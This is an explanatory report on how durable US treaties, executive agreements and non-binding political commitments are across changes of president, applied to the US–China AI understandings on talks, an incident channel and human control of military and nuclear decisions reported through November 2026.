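# How durable are US presidents' political commitments compared with treaties and legislated agreements, and what this means for AI agreements with China

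## What forms can an American promise to another country take?

The president of the United States can make promises to other governments in several forms. The most formal is the treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Other legally binding agreements are less formal and rest on an ordinary act of Congress or on the president's own powers. The least formal promise is the political commitment, which both sides intend to keep but which is not legally binding. The form determines who must approve the promise and how much of it the public can read. Many people assume it also determines how long the promise will last.

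Suppose a US president promises to tell China about serious accidents with advanced AI systems, China promises the same in return, and a new president then takes office. This could happen soon, since Washington and Beijing announced government talks on AI in September 2026 and the next inauguration is on 20 January 2029. Would the new administration keep sending the reports?

Durability here means whether the United States keeps doing what it promised after the presidency changes hands, not whether the text is still formally in force. Officials can ignore a treaty that remains binding, or spend years following an arrangement that has no legal standing. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes an agreement on who governed what in the cities at either end of the Panama Canal. William Howard Taft, then Theodore Roosevelt's secretary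 of war, defended it as temporary and "revocable at will", but later administrations kept to it.

### How each form is made

The executive branch negotiates in every case. An agency that wants a binding agreement first sends the State Department a draft or summary of the text and an explanation of the legal authority it plans to use, which officials call the Circular 175 procedure. Under the department's rules in the Federal Register (2023), the agency may not start negotiating, or later conclude the agreement, until that consultation is complete. The steps after negotiators agree on a text depend on the form of the agreement.

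An **Article II treaty** is named after the article of the Constitution that deals with the presidency. After signature, the president sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee considers it before the full Senate votes on a resolution of consent. Two thirds of the senators present must support the resolution, which means 67 if all hundred attend, and senators can attach conditions. Consent allows the president to ratify the treaty, but the president may still decline. The Senate consented to an arms-reduction treaty with Russia in 2003. George W. Bush had first proposed a non-binding understanding, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a legally binding document, partly to commit the United States firmly, and the Senate insisted that it be a treaty.

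**Congressional-executive agreement.** Here an ordinary statute or joint resolution takes the place of the two-thirds vote. It needs a majority in each house and the president's signature, although opponents in the Senate can usually make the majority find sixty votes to end debate. Congress can vote on a finished text. More often it has already given an agency standing authority to make agreements of a certain kind, and the agency signs without another vote. The US Trade Representative's general negotiating authority supported a recent agreement with Israel on farm trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a briefing from Congress's in-house research office. The authority is sometimes thin. For an agreement to pay Canada for flood protection on the Columbia River, the State Department relied on an existing treaty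 and on a statute that appropriated the money. (The Senate can also authorise later agreements in the text of a treaty, but the department uses that route least.)

The president makes a **sole executive agreement** alone, with no vote in Congress before or after. Bradley and colleagues report that most commentators confine this power to matters the Constitution already gives the president, such as recognising a foreign government or settling financial claims between countries. In practice, presidents appear to use it more widely. The State Department has cited only Article II for a security agreement with Ukraine, for agreements on the legal status of American troops in Ecuador and Paraguay, and for the multilateral agreement that set up the Board of Peace. The courts have said little about where the limit lies.

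**Political commitment.** Nobody outside the executive branch has to approve a political commitment, and the executive branch maintains that it can make one on almost any subject. Some are joint statements issued after a meeting, like the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China pledged to respect each other's sovereignty and settle disputes peacefully. Others have numbered articles and a termination clause, much like treaties, but the governments do not intend them to be legally binding. Recent examples listed by the Congressional Research Service include the June 2026 Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding with Iran and a multilateral understanding on responsible military use of AI. Political commitments require little paperwork. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that his office emails the State Department's treaty lawyers, who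 reply that the text is fine or that "shall" should become "intend to".

### Binding abroad and binding at home

A promise can bind the United States towards other countries without having force inside the United States, and the reverse is also true. People often confuse the two when they argue about how durable a promise is.

International law determines whether an American promise legally binds the United States to another country. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever each state calls it at home. All three binding American forms are therefore treaties under international law, and China could hold the United States to a sole executive agreement as fully as to a text that 67 senators had approved. A country that breaks any of them is legally responsible for the breach, may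 owe reparations, and may face countermeasures, meaning retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful. International law also limits withdrawal.

A political commitment has none of these consequences. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, is working on a definition. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the drafting committee's version, which describes a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. The committee included "as such" because a non-binding text can still have indirect effects. For instance, it can help lawyers interpret a treaty, and it can have binding effects under a participant's own law.

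That last possibility concerns the second test, whether a promise has legal force at home. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts apply a treaty provision directly only if it is *self-executing*, meaning it needs no further statute. Any other provision depends on implementing law, which is the statute, regulation or order that requires people and agencies in the country to do what the government promised abroad. A congressional-executive agreement usually gets its domestic force from the statute behind it. Courts have let some sole executive agreements override state law, within narrow limits. A political commitment has no domestic force of its own.

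A non-binding commitment can still gain legal force through domestic law. The Kimberley Process is a non-binding arrangement among governments to keep diamonds that finance wars out of world trade. Congress wrote it into the Clean Diamond Trade Act, so an American importer who ignores it breaks US law. Bank regulators likewise turned the Basel Accords, which are non-binding international standards, into binding rules for American banks. A treaty that is neither self-executing nor implemented by legislation, on the other hand, binds the United States internationally, but American judges can't apply it as law.

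This second test may well matter more for durability. A new president can quickly drop a policy towards a foreign government, whereas a statute stays in place until Congress changes it. The protection a statute gives depends on how much discretion it leaves the president.

| Form | Who approves it | Binds under international law? | Force inside the United States | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
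| Article II treaty | Two thirds of senators present | Yes | Direct if self-executing, otherwise through implementing law | Senate publishes the text |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, by statute, before or after the deal | Yes | Usually through the statute | State Department website, with exceptions |
| Sole executive agreement | President alone | Yes | Limited | State Department website, with exceptions |
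| Political commitment | President or agency alone | No | None of its own | Only "qualifying" ones, with exceptions |

### How lawyers tell a binding text from a political commitment

In American practice, whether an international document is legally binding depends mainly on what the parties intended. Its title does not decide the matter, as the State Department explained in a 1994 memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*. Lawyers infer intent from the document's language, the circumstances of the deal and what the governments said about it at the time.

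Under the State Department's 2023 rules, a binding international agreement needs at least two parties that intend to be legally bound, each of them a state, a state agency or an intergovernmental organisation. A president's one-sided promise to send earthquake relief therefore does not qualify. The agreement must also deal with more than a trivial matter and be specific enough to judge whether a party has performed. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too vague. Form matters less, but the absence of signatures, final clauses or a date of entry into force can be evidence that the parties did not intend to be legally bound.

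The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators who want to avoid legal obligation to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead of "shall", "agree" or "undertake". The governments are called "participants" instead of "parties", and the document "comes into operation" instead of entering into force. In a hypothetical clause on AI accidents, "The Parties shall notify each other within 24 hours" would read as a binding obligation if it appeared in a signed text with an entry-into-force date, while "The participants intend to notify each other promptly" would read as a political commitment in a statement after a summit. In American usage, "will" can signal either kind of commitment, and the United States has used the title "Memorandum of Understanding" for both binding and non-binding texts.

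Officials often ignore this advice. Bradley and colleagues searched their collection of non-binding texts and found "will" in 84% of joint statements and "shall" in 12%. Among the more formal non-binding agreements, 45% used "shall", as did 31% of those that expressly said they were non-binding. Termination or withdrawal clauses, which might suggest legal obligation, appeared in 84% of the expressly non-binding texts and only 51% of the rest. Wording alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an agreement is binding, and an express disclaimer is better evidence than any choice of verb.

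Unless a text says it is not binding, the governments that sign it can disagree about whether it is. In the 1990s Washington regarded certain defence memoranda as binding, while Australia, Canada and Britain regarded them as political. In 2019 the State Department told a senator that a migration deal with Mexico was binding, but according to an American government lawyer, Mexico considered it non-binding. These were friendly governments with long experience of one another's legal practices. A text on AI that didn't specify whether it was binding would risk the same dispute between less friendly governments.

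### How common each form is

Few of the international agreements the United States makes are now treaties. According to a State Department count in Bradley (2024), *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, the country concluded 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements of all kinds between 1939 and 1989, or about seventeen executive agreements for every treaty. Presidents have since sent the Senate fewer and fewer treaties. Bill Clinton sent about 23 a year, George W. Bush about twelve and Barack Obama about five. Donald Trump sent five in the first three and a half years of his first term. John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told a House committee in 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Binding executive agreements have also declined, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

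Political commitments were harder to count because no government office kept a full list. Bradley and colleagues built two databases. For joint statements, they searched presidential papers and State Department releases, mostly from the 1990s onwards, and gathered more than 800. For formal non-binding agreements, they examined 82 agencies and offices, filed freedom-of-information requests with 23, and sued the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, which had been among the least responsive. This produced more than 2,400 texts from 34 agencies. The State Department appears on only 252, compared with 540 for Defense and 318 for Energy, so much American diplomacy happens outside the department meant to oversee it.

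Many agreements cover routine matters. About 57% of the formal agreements provide for cooperation between regulators and 53% for exchanging information, and many do both. A 2009 memorandum between the US Department of Energy and China's housing ministry, for example, set up joint research on energy-efficient buildings. If one side stops contributing to a project like that, the other can stop too and neither loses much, so legal enforcement would add little.

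The number of non-binding agreements in the collection grows over time, faster from the late 2000s. By 2016, the last year of the comparison, they were beginning to outnumber binding agreements. The trend is probably real, since nearly every official whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed reported relying on non-binding agreements more, but its size is much less certain. Old paper files are hard to find, so the collection undercounts the early years, which makes the growth look larger. Missing Defense Department records may make it look smaller, because the department identified some 6,000 documents that might fit the request and had handed over only several hundred when the study closed. The count also gives a customs memorandum the same weight as a nuclear deal, and it doesn't measure how long either lasted.

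Officials often choose the weaker form, largely because it is faster and lets them act without Congress, but this makes their promises less credible. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that her office generally preferred binding agreements for sharing information because they put more emphasis on the commitment. In her lecture slides, *Nonbinding International Agreements*, Hathaway adds that non-binding texts may suit fast-moving technology and that states may prefer them on politically sensitive subjects. AI fits both descriptions. She also notes that a state which has to make a large commitment up front may want a binding text, to improve the odds that its partner performs. A state might well want one for a promise to halt a major training run before the other side halts its own, but a promise to share accident reports would not call for it.

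### What Congress and the public get to see

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after a Senate subcommittee discovered military aid and base agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. The act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every binding agreement other than a treaty within sixty days of its entry into force. The State Department interpreted the act as excluding political commitments, and for half a century presidents had no general duty to report them.

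That changed on 19 September 2023, when amendments from the previous December took effect. The department must now report every month, explain the legal authority for each agreement, and publish most texts within 120 days of when they take effect. These requirements also cover "qualifying non-binding instruments". A political commitment qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used the second route to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the department included the diplomatic notes in its report the following month.

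The exceptions are broad, and some are relevant to AI. Congress exempted any non-binding instrument made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Under State Department rules, texts recording the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials will mostly not go to Congress if they are public within thirty days. This would normally cover a joint statement after a summit.

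Sometimes the two governments issue no joint statement. In 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on cybersecurity. The White House announced it in a fact sheet and Beijing in a readout (a government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side has not necessarily agreed to). In 2023 Bradley and colleagues described the underlying agreement as still undisclosed.

Congress also ordered regular audits from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The first, *International Commitments* (2026), covered the 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late at one or both of the required points, on average by a little over two monthly cycles. One agreement concluded in November 2024 reached Congress about five months later. Publication was late more often. From a sample of 156,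 GAO estimated that the department met the 120-day deadline for about 53% overall, with rates of 78% for non-binding instruments and 38% for binding agreements. The higher rate for non-binding instruments is surprising, and it suggests that the delays have more to do with clerical problems than with a wish to hide political commitments. Officials blamed administrative errors, uncertified translations and slow mail.

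Missing reports are more serious than late ones, but GAO could establish less about them in its audit because it reviewed only what agencies had submitted and did not search for agreements they had kept back. Each month the State Department asks agencies for non-binding instruments but tells them to reply only if they have something to report, so an agency that doesn't reply may have made no promises or may have forgotten to report one. GAO concluded that the department lacks reasonable assurance that it is finding every agreement. GAO recommended asking agencies to confirm periodically that they had nothing more to submit, but the department rejected the idea as unreasonable.

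The explanations of legal authority are also thin. Congress had wanted a detailed description for each non-binding instrument, but the department used one blanket paragraph about the president's power to conduct foreign relations for all of them. A new administration reading the file on a promise to China may learn its wording but little about how anyone expected to carry it out.

The amended Case-Zablocki Act requires agencies to put oral international agreements in writing. The Congressional Research Service found no equally explicit requirement for non-binding oral promises. If one leader gives another such an assurance in conversation, the next president may therefore have no agreed text to refer to.

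## What have American and Chinese leaders promised each other about AI?

American and Chinese leaders have made a few promises about AI since November 2023, and all of them look like political commitments. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks, and later agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi have since agreed to new talks, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and human involvement in military decisions. The Senate did not vote on any of these promises, and each government mostly published its own account of them.

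| Meeting | Promise about AI | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near San Francisco, November 2023 | Hold government talks | White House summary | Official summary |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No new promise; officials held the talks | Official readout | Official readout |
| Lima, November 2024 | Keep human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | White House summary | Official summary with a matching sentence |
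| Busan, October 2025 | None announced | Fact sheet on trade | AI listed as a possible area of cooperation |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Hold government talks | Television interviews | Foreign Ministry briefing |
| Washington, September 2026 | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and a channel for incidents | White House fact sheet | Text on the State Council's website |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Involve humans in military decisions | Television interview | General remark by Xi on human control of AI |

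### Biden and Xi, 2023 to 2024

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The White House wrote in its summary that the two leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks", and Beijing listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. Neither side announced a date or an agenda for the talks.

The talks took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and were the first meeting between the two governments devoted to AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes the readout each government published. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two governments issued no joint statement and agreed on no rules or joint projects. American officials complained about misuse of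 AI, including by China, while Chinese officials objected to US limits on exports of AI chips.

The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US team and brought specialists in AI safety. The Foreign Ministry department that handles North America led China's team, with the ministries that write technical rules in support. Geopolitechs infers that Washington treated the meeting as specialised talks on managing risk, while Beijing also wanted it to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done.

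If that reading is right, a new American president is only one of the things that could end such talks. Beijing suspended the climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and it could also suspend AI talks over an unrelated dispute.

Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima in November 2024, less than two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need for humans to keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Beijing's summary included a matching sentence. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

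The sentence does not define human control. An officer who reads the raw radar data and decides what it means is clearly in control, but an officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may not be. Neither leader announced a way to check compliance or a change to existing practice.

### Trump and Xi take up the subject again

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and spent most of the meeting on trade. Beijing's summary listed AI among the areas where the countries might cooperate, along with telecoms fraud and infectious disease. The White House fact sheet was about trade. Neither government announced AI talks.

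The two presidents did agree to talk about AI when Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May described the trip as the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Beijing was the first to announce the AI dialogue. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in reply to a reporter's question that the presidents had agreed to hold one between their governments, as China's state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs noted at the time that the White House had still not formally announced a dialogue.

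Americans got their information from television interviews. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He expected them to set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal groups. Trump was less definite when asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. He replied "That could be", then said that competitors found it hard to agree on such things, and then that "we want to have some guardrails".

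Guo had described a different purpose, developing and governing AI for the common welfare of the international community, and had not mentioned keeping models away from anyone. The two governments had therefore agreed to meet without giving the public a shared account of the meetings' purpose. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments from specialists on US–China technology ties, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

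People also disagreed about why Washington wanted the talks. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to a July summary in Asia Times (2026). Former American officials said that talks about AI safety give Washington useful information on China's advances, risks and weaknesses, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The second motive seems more likely to appeal to a later president, including one who distrusts Beijing, because the United States would gain information from the meetings even without an agreement.

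### Two texts from the Washington summit

Bessent discussed trade and AI with Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent was pleased with the result, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). His main concern that weekend was the incident channel, Berkowitz (2026) reported in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

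On 25 September the White House published its results in a second *Fact Sheet* (2026). Beijing posted its own text on the State Council's website the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the AI passages from both texts, which match almost sentence for sentence. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a date for the next exchange, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

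The remaining differences are small:

- The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue. Beijing wrote that they had agreed on its establishment.
- The American text put the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text put it "in November 2026".
- The White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for it. Beijing called it AI.

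The disagreement over the name is odd because, as Berkowitz reported, the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". Beijing's official text the next day still used "AI", and so did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the agency's first bulletin on the agreement. The choice of name changes nothing of substance, but a reader who had only the American version would not have known that Beijing's text departed from what the White House had announced.

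The incident channel is the most concrete promise so far, but it is thinly described. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, the public texts don't make clear whether a message would be called for, or how soon, if thieves copied a Chinese company's most capable model or an American laboratory lost control of a system during a test. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

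Staffing may matter more than definitions to how long the channel lasts. Once a named office is answering messages and practising with its counterpart, a new president has to decide to stop it, whereas an agreement to set up a channel can lapse if the president does nothing. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Beijing also announced a commitment that could end up better documented. The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Chinese readout described in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The memorandum would cover military crises in general, so it would not be an AI agreement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated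 Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make the current stability "more durable and institutionalized". That may well be the intention, but the institutions for AI had not yet been set up.

Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry both qualified the outcome. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 28 September Guo said that China was ready to continue exchanges with the United States through the government dialogue and similar frameworks, as Xinhua reported in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He also repeated that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, a position that China had taken at the time of the Geneva talks and that the United States had not endorsed then.

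### The Shenzhen understanding

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the governments planned to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" (reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

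Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The most far-reaching promise in the whole record came out a day later, when Bessent gave an interview to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent's words at some length. Bessent called the agreement very important and worded it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
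- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. The first covers every military decision, which would include a drone choosing its own route or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile. The other two cover only major actions, and the last covers only the launch of an operation, so it would let machines choose targets once the fighting had begun. Officials could keep the narrowest promise while breaking the widest. A written text would normally show which promise the leaders meant, but Bessent did not cite any text.

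In Beijing's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xi was saying what the countries should do, and the report contains no agreement on military decisions. It does say that the two sides "agreed" at the meeting on an action plan for the overall relationship, so Xinhua was willing to report agreements when Beijing wanted them known.

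Xi may have accepted the point in conversation without wanting to publish it. Bessent may have overstated a general exchange about human control, or the Chinese side may have considered its own sentence sufficient. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, a report for the technology site TechRadar, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

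Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect it. That competition continued in the week of the meeting, when the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### Joint texts, Congress and the November deadline

No joint text on AI appears to be public for any of these meetings. The closest substitutes are the pairs of matching sentences from Lima and Washington, which are so similar that officials probably negotiated them and then published them separately. A later administration can learn more from these than from an ordinary readout, because it can compare the versions and see where they agree. For the May 2026 promise, it would have a Chinese briefing and some American interviews, and for Shenzhen, Bessent's recollection.

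The lack of signed documents is also the main reason to class all these promises as political commitments. A promise to "exchange views" is too vague for anyone to judge whether it has been kept. The promises to meet by November and to set up a channel are more specific, and State Department lawyers advise negotiators to avoid the verb "agreed" in a non-binding text. But nobody has published signatures, a date of entry into force or a termination clause. Neither government seems to have claimed that it is legally bound, though neither has publicly ruled it out.

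It is unclear whether the State Department reported any of the promises to Congress. All of them came after the 2023 reporting rules took effect, but the rules' exceptions could cover most of them. The September 2026 fact sheet was public within hours of the visit's end, inside the thirty-day limit for summit outcomes. The planned military memorandum may fall under the Defense Department's exemption. If the Shenzhen promise was only spoken, there may be no document to send, even if a committee asked for one.

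It is also unclear whether the SI Dialogue met by its November deadline. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the Chinese department responsible, according to a brief 华尔街见闻 item, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the talks were still to come, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session since. Washington could perhaps count the leaders' discussion in Shenzhen as a session, because Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue.

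A delay of a few weeks would mean little, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The uncertainty is a bigger problem, because the November date was one of the few parts of the September agreement that outsiders could check, and they can't tell whether the governments kept it.

### What happened to the Biden-era promises after January 2025

When Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, he inherited two AI understandings with China from Biden: the channel opened in Geneva and the sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima. His return is the only change of president that any US–China understanding on AI has been through.

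The Geneva channel lapsed after one meeting, although officials had agreed to hold a second. Many people expected the new administration to restart the talks, but Geopolitechs describes it as lukewarm and says negotiations focused on chip exports and access to computing power. According to a Chinese-language summary, 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), Reuters reported in early September 2026 that the meeting then in preparation would be the first formal one devoted to AI since Trump's return. About 28 months passed between the Geneva meeting and the weekend talks before the Washington summit.

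The change of president can't explain all of the delay. About eight of those 28 months fell within Biden's term, when talks were already slow even though his administration had negotiated the channel and wanted to continue it. The remaining twenty months under Trump are long enough to suggest that the new administration's priorities made a difference, but nobody can say how soon a second Biden administration or a Harris administration would have met the Chinese again.

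A promise to keep talking, with no schedule and no permanent staff, ends when officials stop arranging meetings, so Trump did not need to withdraw from anything.

It is harder to establish what has become of the Lima sentence. Public accounts of the 2026 summits do not show Trump and Xi repeating it, and Trump does not appear to have renounced it, so in that sense it has survived. But each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of the decision to start a nuclear war, since no leader has an obvious interest in handing that decision to a machine. If both kept humans in charge, that would be weak evidence that the promise had influenced them. If either had begun to automate part of the decision, outsiders would probably not know.

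The SI Dialogue seems to have replaced the 2024 Geneva talks rather than renewed them, although the subject is the same. Chow called the May 2026 agreement a renewed dialogue, but in September both governments wrote of establishing a dialogue rather than resuming one, and neither mentioned Geneva in the passage on AI. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in 2024, whereas Bessent's Treasury led it in 2026, when AI was discussed alongside tariffs. The published results from Geneva also included no counterpart to the incident channel.

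Moving the AI talks to the Treasury could both help and hurt their durability. A treasury secretary who has the president's confidence and meets Chinese officials regularly can get things done quickly. The September talks came four months after the May promise, while Biden's team needed six months. But the next treasury secretary may have little interest in AI, and a collapse in the trade talks could end the AI talks too.

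The Shenzhen promise, as Bessent describes it, is wider than the Lima one because it also covers military action without nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, since a human who is "involved" in a decision may have less say than one who controls it. Both promises cover a nuclear strike, which would count as a major military operation under any reading. They don't conflict on that point, and nothing in Bessent's remarks suggests that the newer promise cancels the older. The Lima promise is better documented, with matching sentences in both governments' summaries.

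The governments probably resumed talks because of advances in AI. When Bessent explained the talks in May, he said that American companies' models were improving very quickly, and his first example was Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. He did not mention any obligation from 2024. The evidence is only a few remarks and the timing, and a calmer trade relationship must also have helped. Still, the Geneva promise appears to have done little to bring about the later talks, which began once both governments had new reasons to want them.

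## How can a president leave each kind of commitment?

A US president can leave nearly every kind of international commitment without asking Congress. The president can drop a political commitment, such as the promises on AI that Trump and Xi have made, just by no longer keeping it. The president normally leaves a binding agreement by sending the other side formal notice and waiting for a period fixed in the text, often six months or a year. Statutes are the exception, because only Congress can repeal them.

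Lawyers still disagree about how much of this practice the Constitution allows. Since 2019, Congress has passed two laws, each meant to delay or prevent a president's withdrawal from a particular treaty. Trump disregarded the first, and no president has yet tested the second.

### Notices, breaches and repeals

A government does not have to give notice when it abandons a political commitment. Any termination clause in the text is no more binding than the rest. It can therefore be hard to tell when such a commitment ended, as with the Geneva talks on AI.

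International law applies the same exit rules to all binding agreements, however the United States approved them. A country may leave in the way the text permits, or at any time if the other parties agree. Its obligations continue until any notice period ends, so a president who stops complying before then breaks the agreement. A serious breach by one side can also entitle the other to suspend or end the agreement. If the text has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that the parties can't leave unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The United States nevertheless withdrew in 2005 from a protocol on settling consular disputes that had no withdrawal clause.

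Under American law, a president can leave a sole executive agreement without consulting Congress, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. A president who can't get Congress to repeal a statute can still enforce it weakly or use any waiver it contains.

### The Constitution's silence on ending treaties

The Constitution says how to make treaties but not how to end them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how presidents came to end treaties themselves. In 1798, as a naval conflict with France approached, Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States, and John Adams signed it. Congress has not ended a treaty that way since.

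For most of the nineteenth century, Congress and the president shared the decision to end a treaty. Congress would authorise or instruct the president to give notice, or approve a notice he had already given. After Congress voted in 1846 to end an arrangement with Britain over the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American minister in London that the president had a duty to conform. President Polk gave up little by conforming, because he had asked for the resolution and it left the decision to him. In 1899 William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own. Later presidents followed his example, and the practice became normal during the twentieth century. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at Chicago, told E&E News that presidents acting alone had carried out almost all American treaty withdrawals of the past fifty years.

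People who want a role for Congress argue that ending a treaty should require at least the Senate's consent. They note that the Constitution makes both statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land, and that a statute ends only through the process that created it. Defenders of the president's power to end treaties alone reply that the Senate must confirm senior officials, yet the president can dismiss many of them without its consent. They add that a Senate vote doesn't make a treaty, since the president still decides afterwards whether to ratify it.

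Ending a treaty is not much like repealing a statute or dismissing an official. Congress can enact a statute over a president's veto, but it can't make a treaty without the president. And a dismissed official, unlike a treaty, usually has no foreign government relying on him.

The mainstream view among specialists, as the former deputy climate envoy Sue Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith describe it in a 2026 article for Just Security, is that a president may unilaterally leave a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the withdrawal and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute has limited it. Harold Koh, a Yale professor and former State Department legal adviser, disagrees. According to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026), he argued in 2018 that a president has no authority to leave any international agreement unilaterally. Galbraith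 has called the case for requiring approval an uphill argument in light of past practice. That seems right, although past practice is weaker evidence of presidential authority when Congress has seldom objected.

### Goldwater v. Carter

In 1979 the Supreme Court had its one chance to decide whether a president can leave a treaty without Congress's consent. Jimmy Carter had announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing and end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave on a year's notice. Congress had already passed a law expressing its view that the president should consult it before any change affecting the treaty, but Carter gave notice without its consent. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued.

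A district judge ruled for Goldwater. The appeals court reversed that decision on 30 November 1979, holding that Carter had acted constitutionally in the circumstances. Two weeks later, with the treaty due to end on 1 January, the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. It heard no oral argument, and the nine justices went several ways:

- William Rehnquist, joined by Warren Burger, Potter Stewart and John Paul Stevens, called the dispute a *political question*, meaning one that judges must leave to Congress and the president. He relied on the Constitution's silence about the Senate's part in ending a treaty, and on the subject being foreign relations.
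- Lewis Powell thought the lawsuit premature. The Senate had debated a resolution claiming a say in ending defence treaties but had never held a final vote on it, so Congress had not yet confronted the president.
- Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result and gave no reasons.
- Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted a full hearing. Blackmun called the time pressure illusory, because if Carter lacked the power to end the treaty, his notice had no legal effect.
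- William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the narrow ground that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise, and the treaty depended on treating Taiwan's government as China's.

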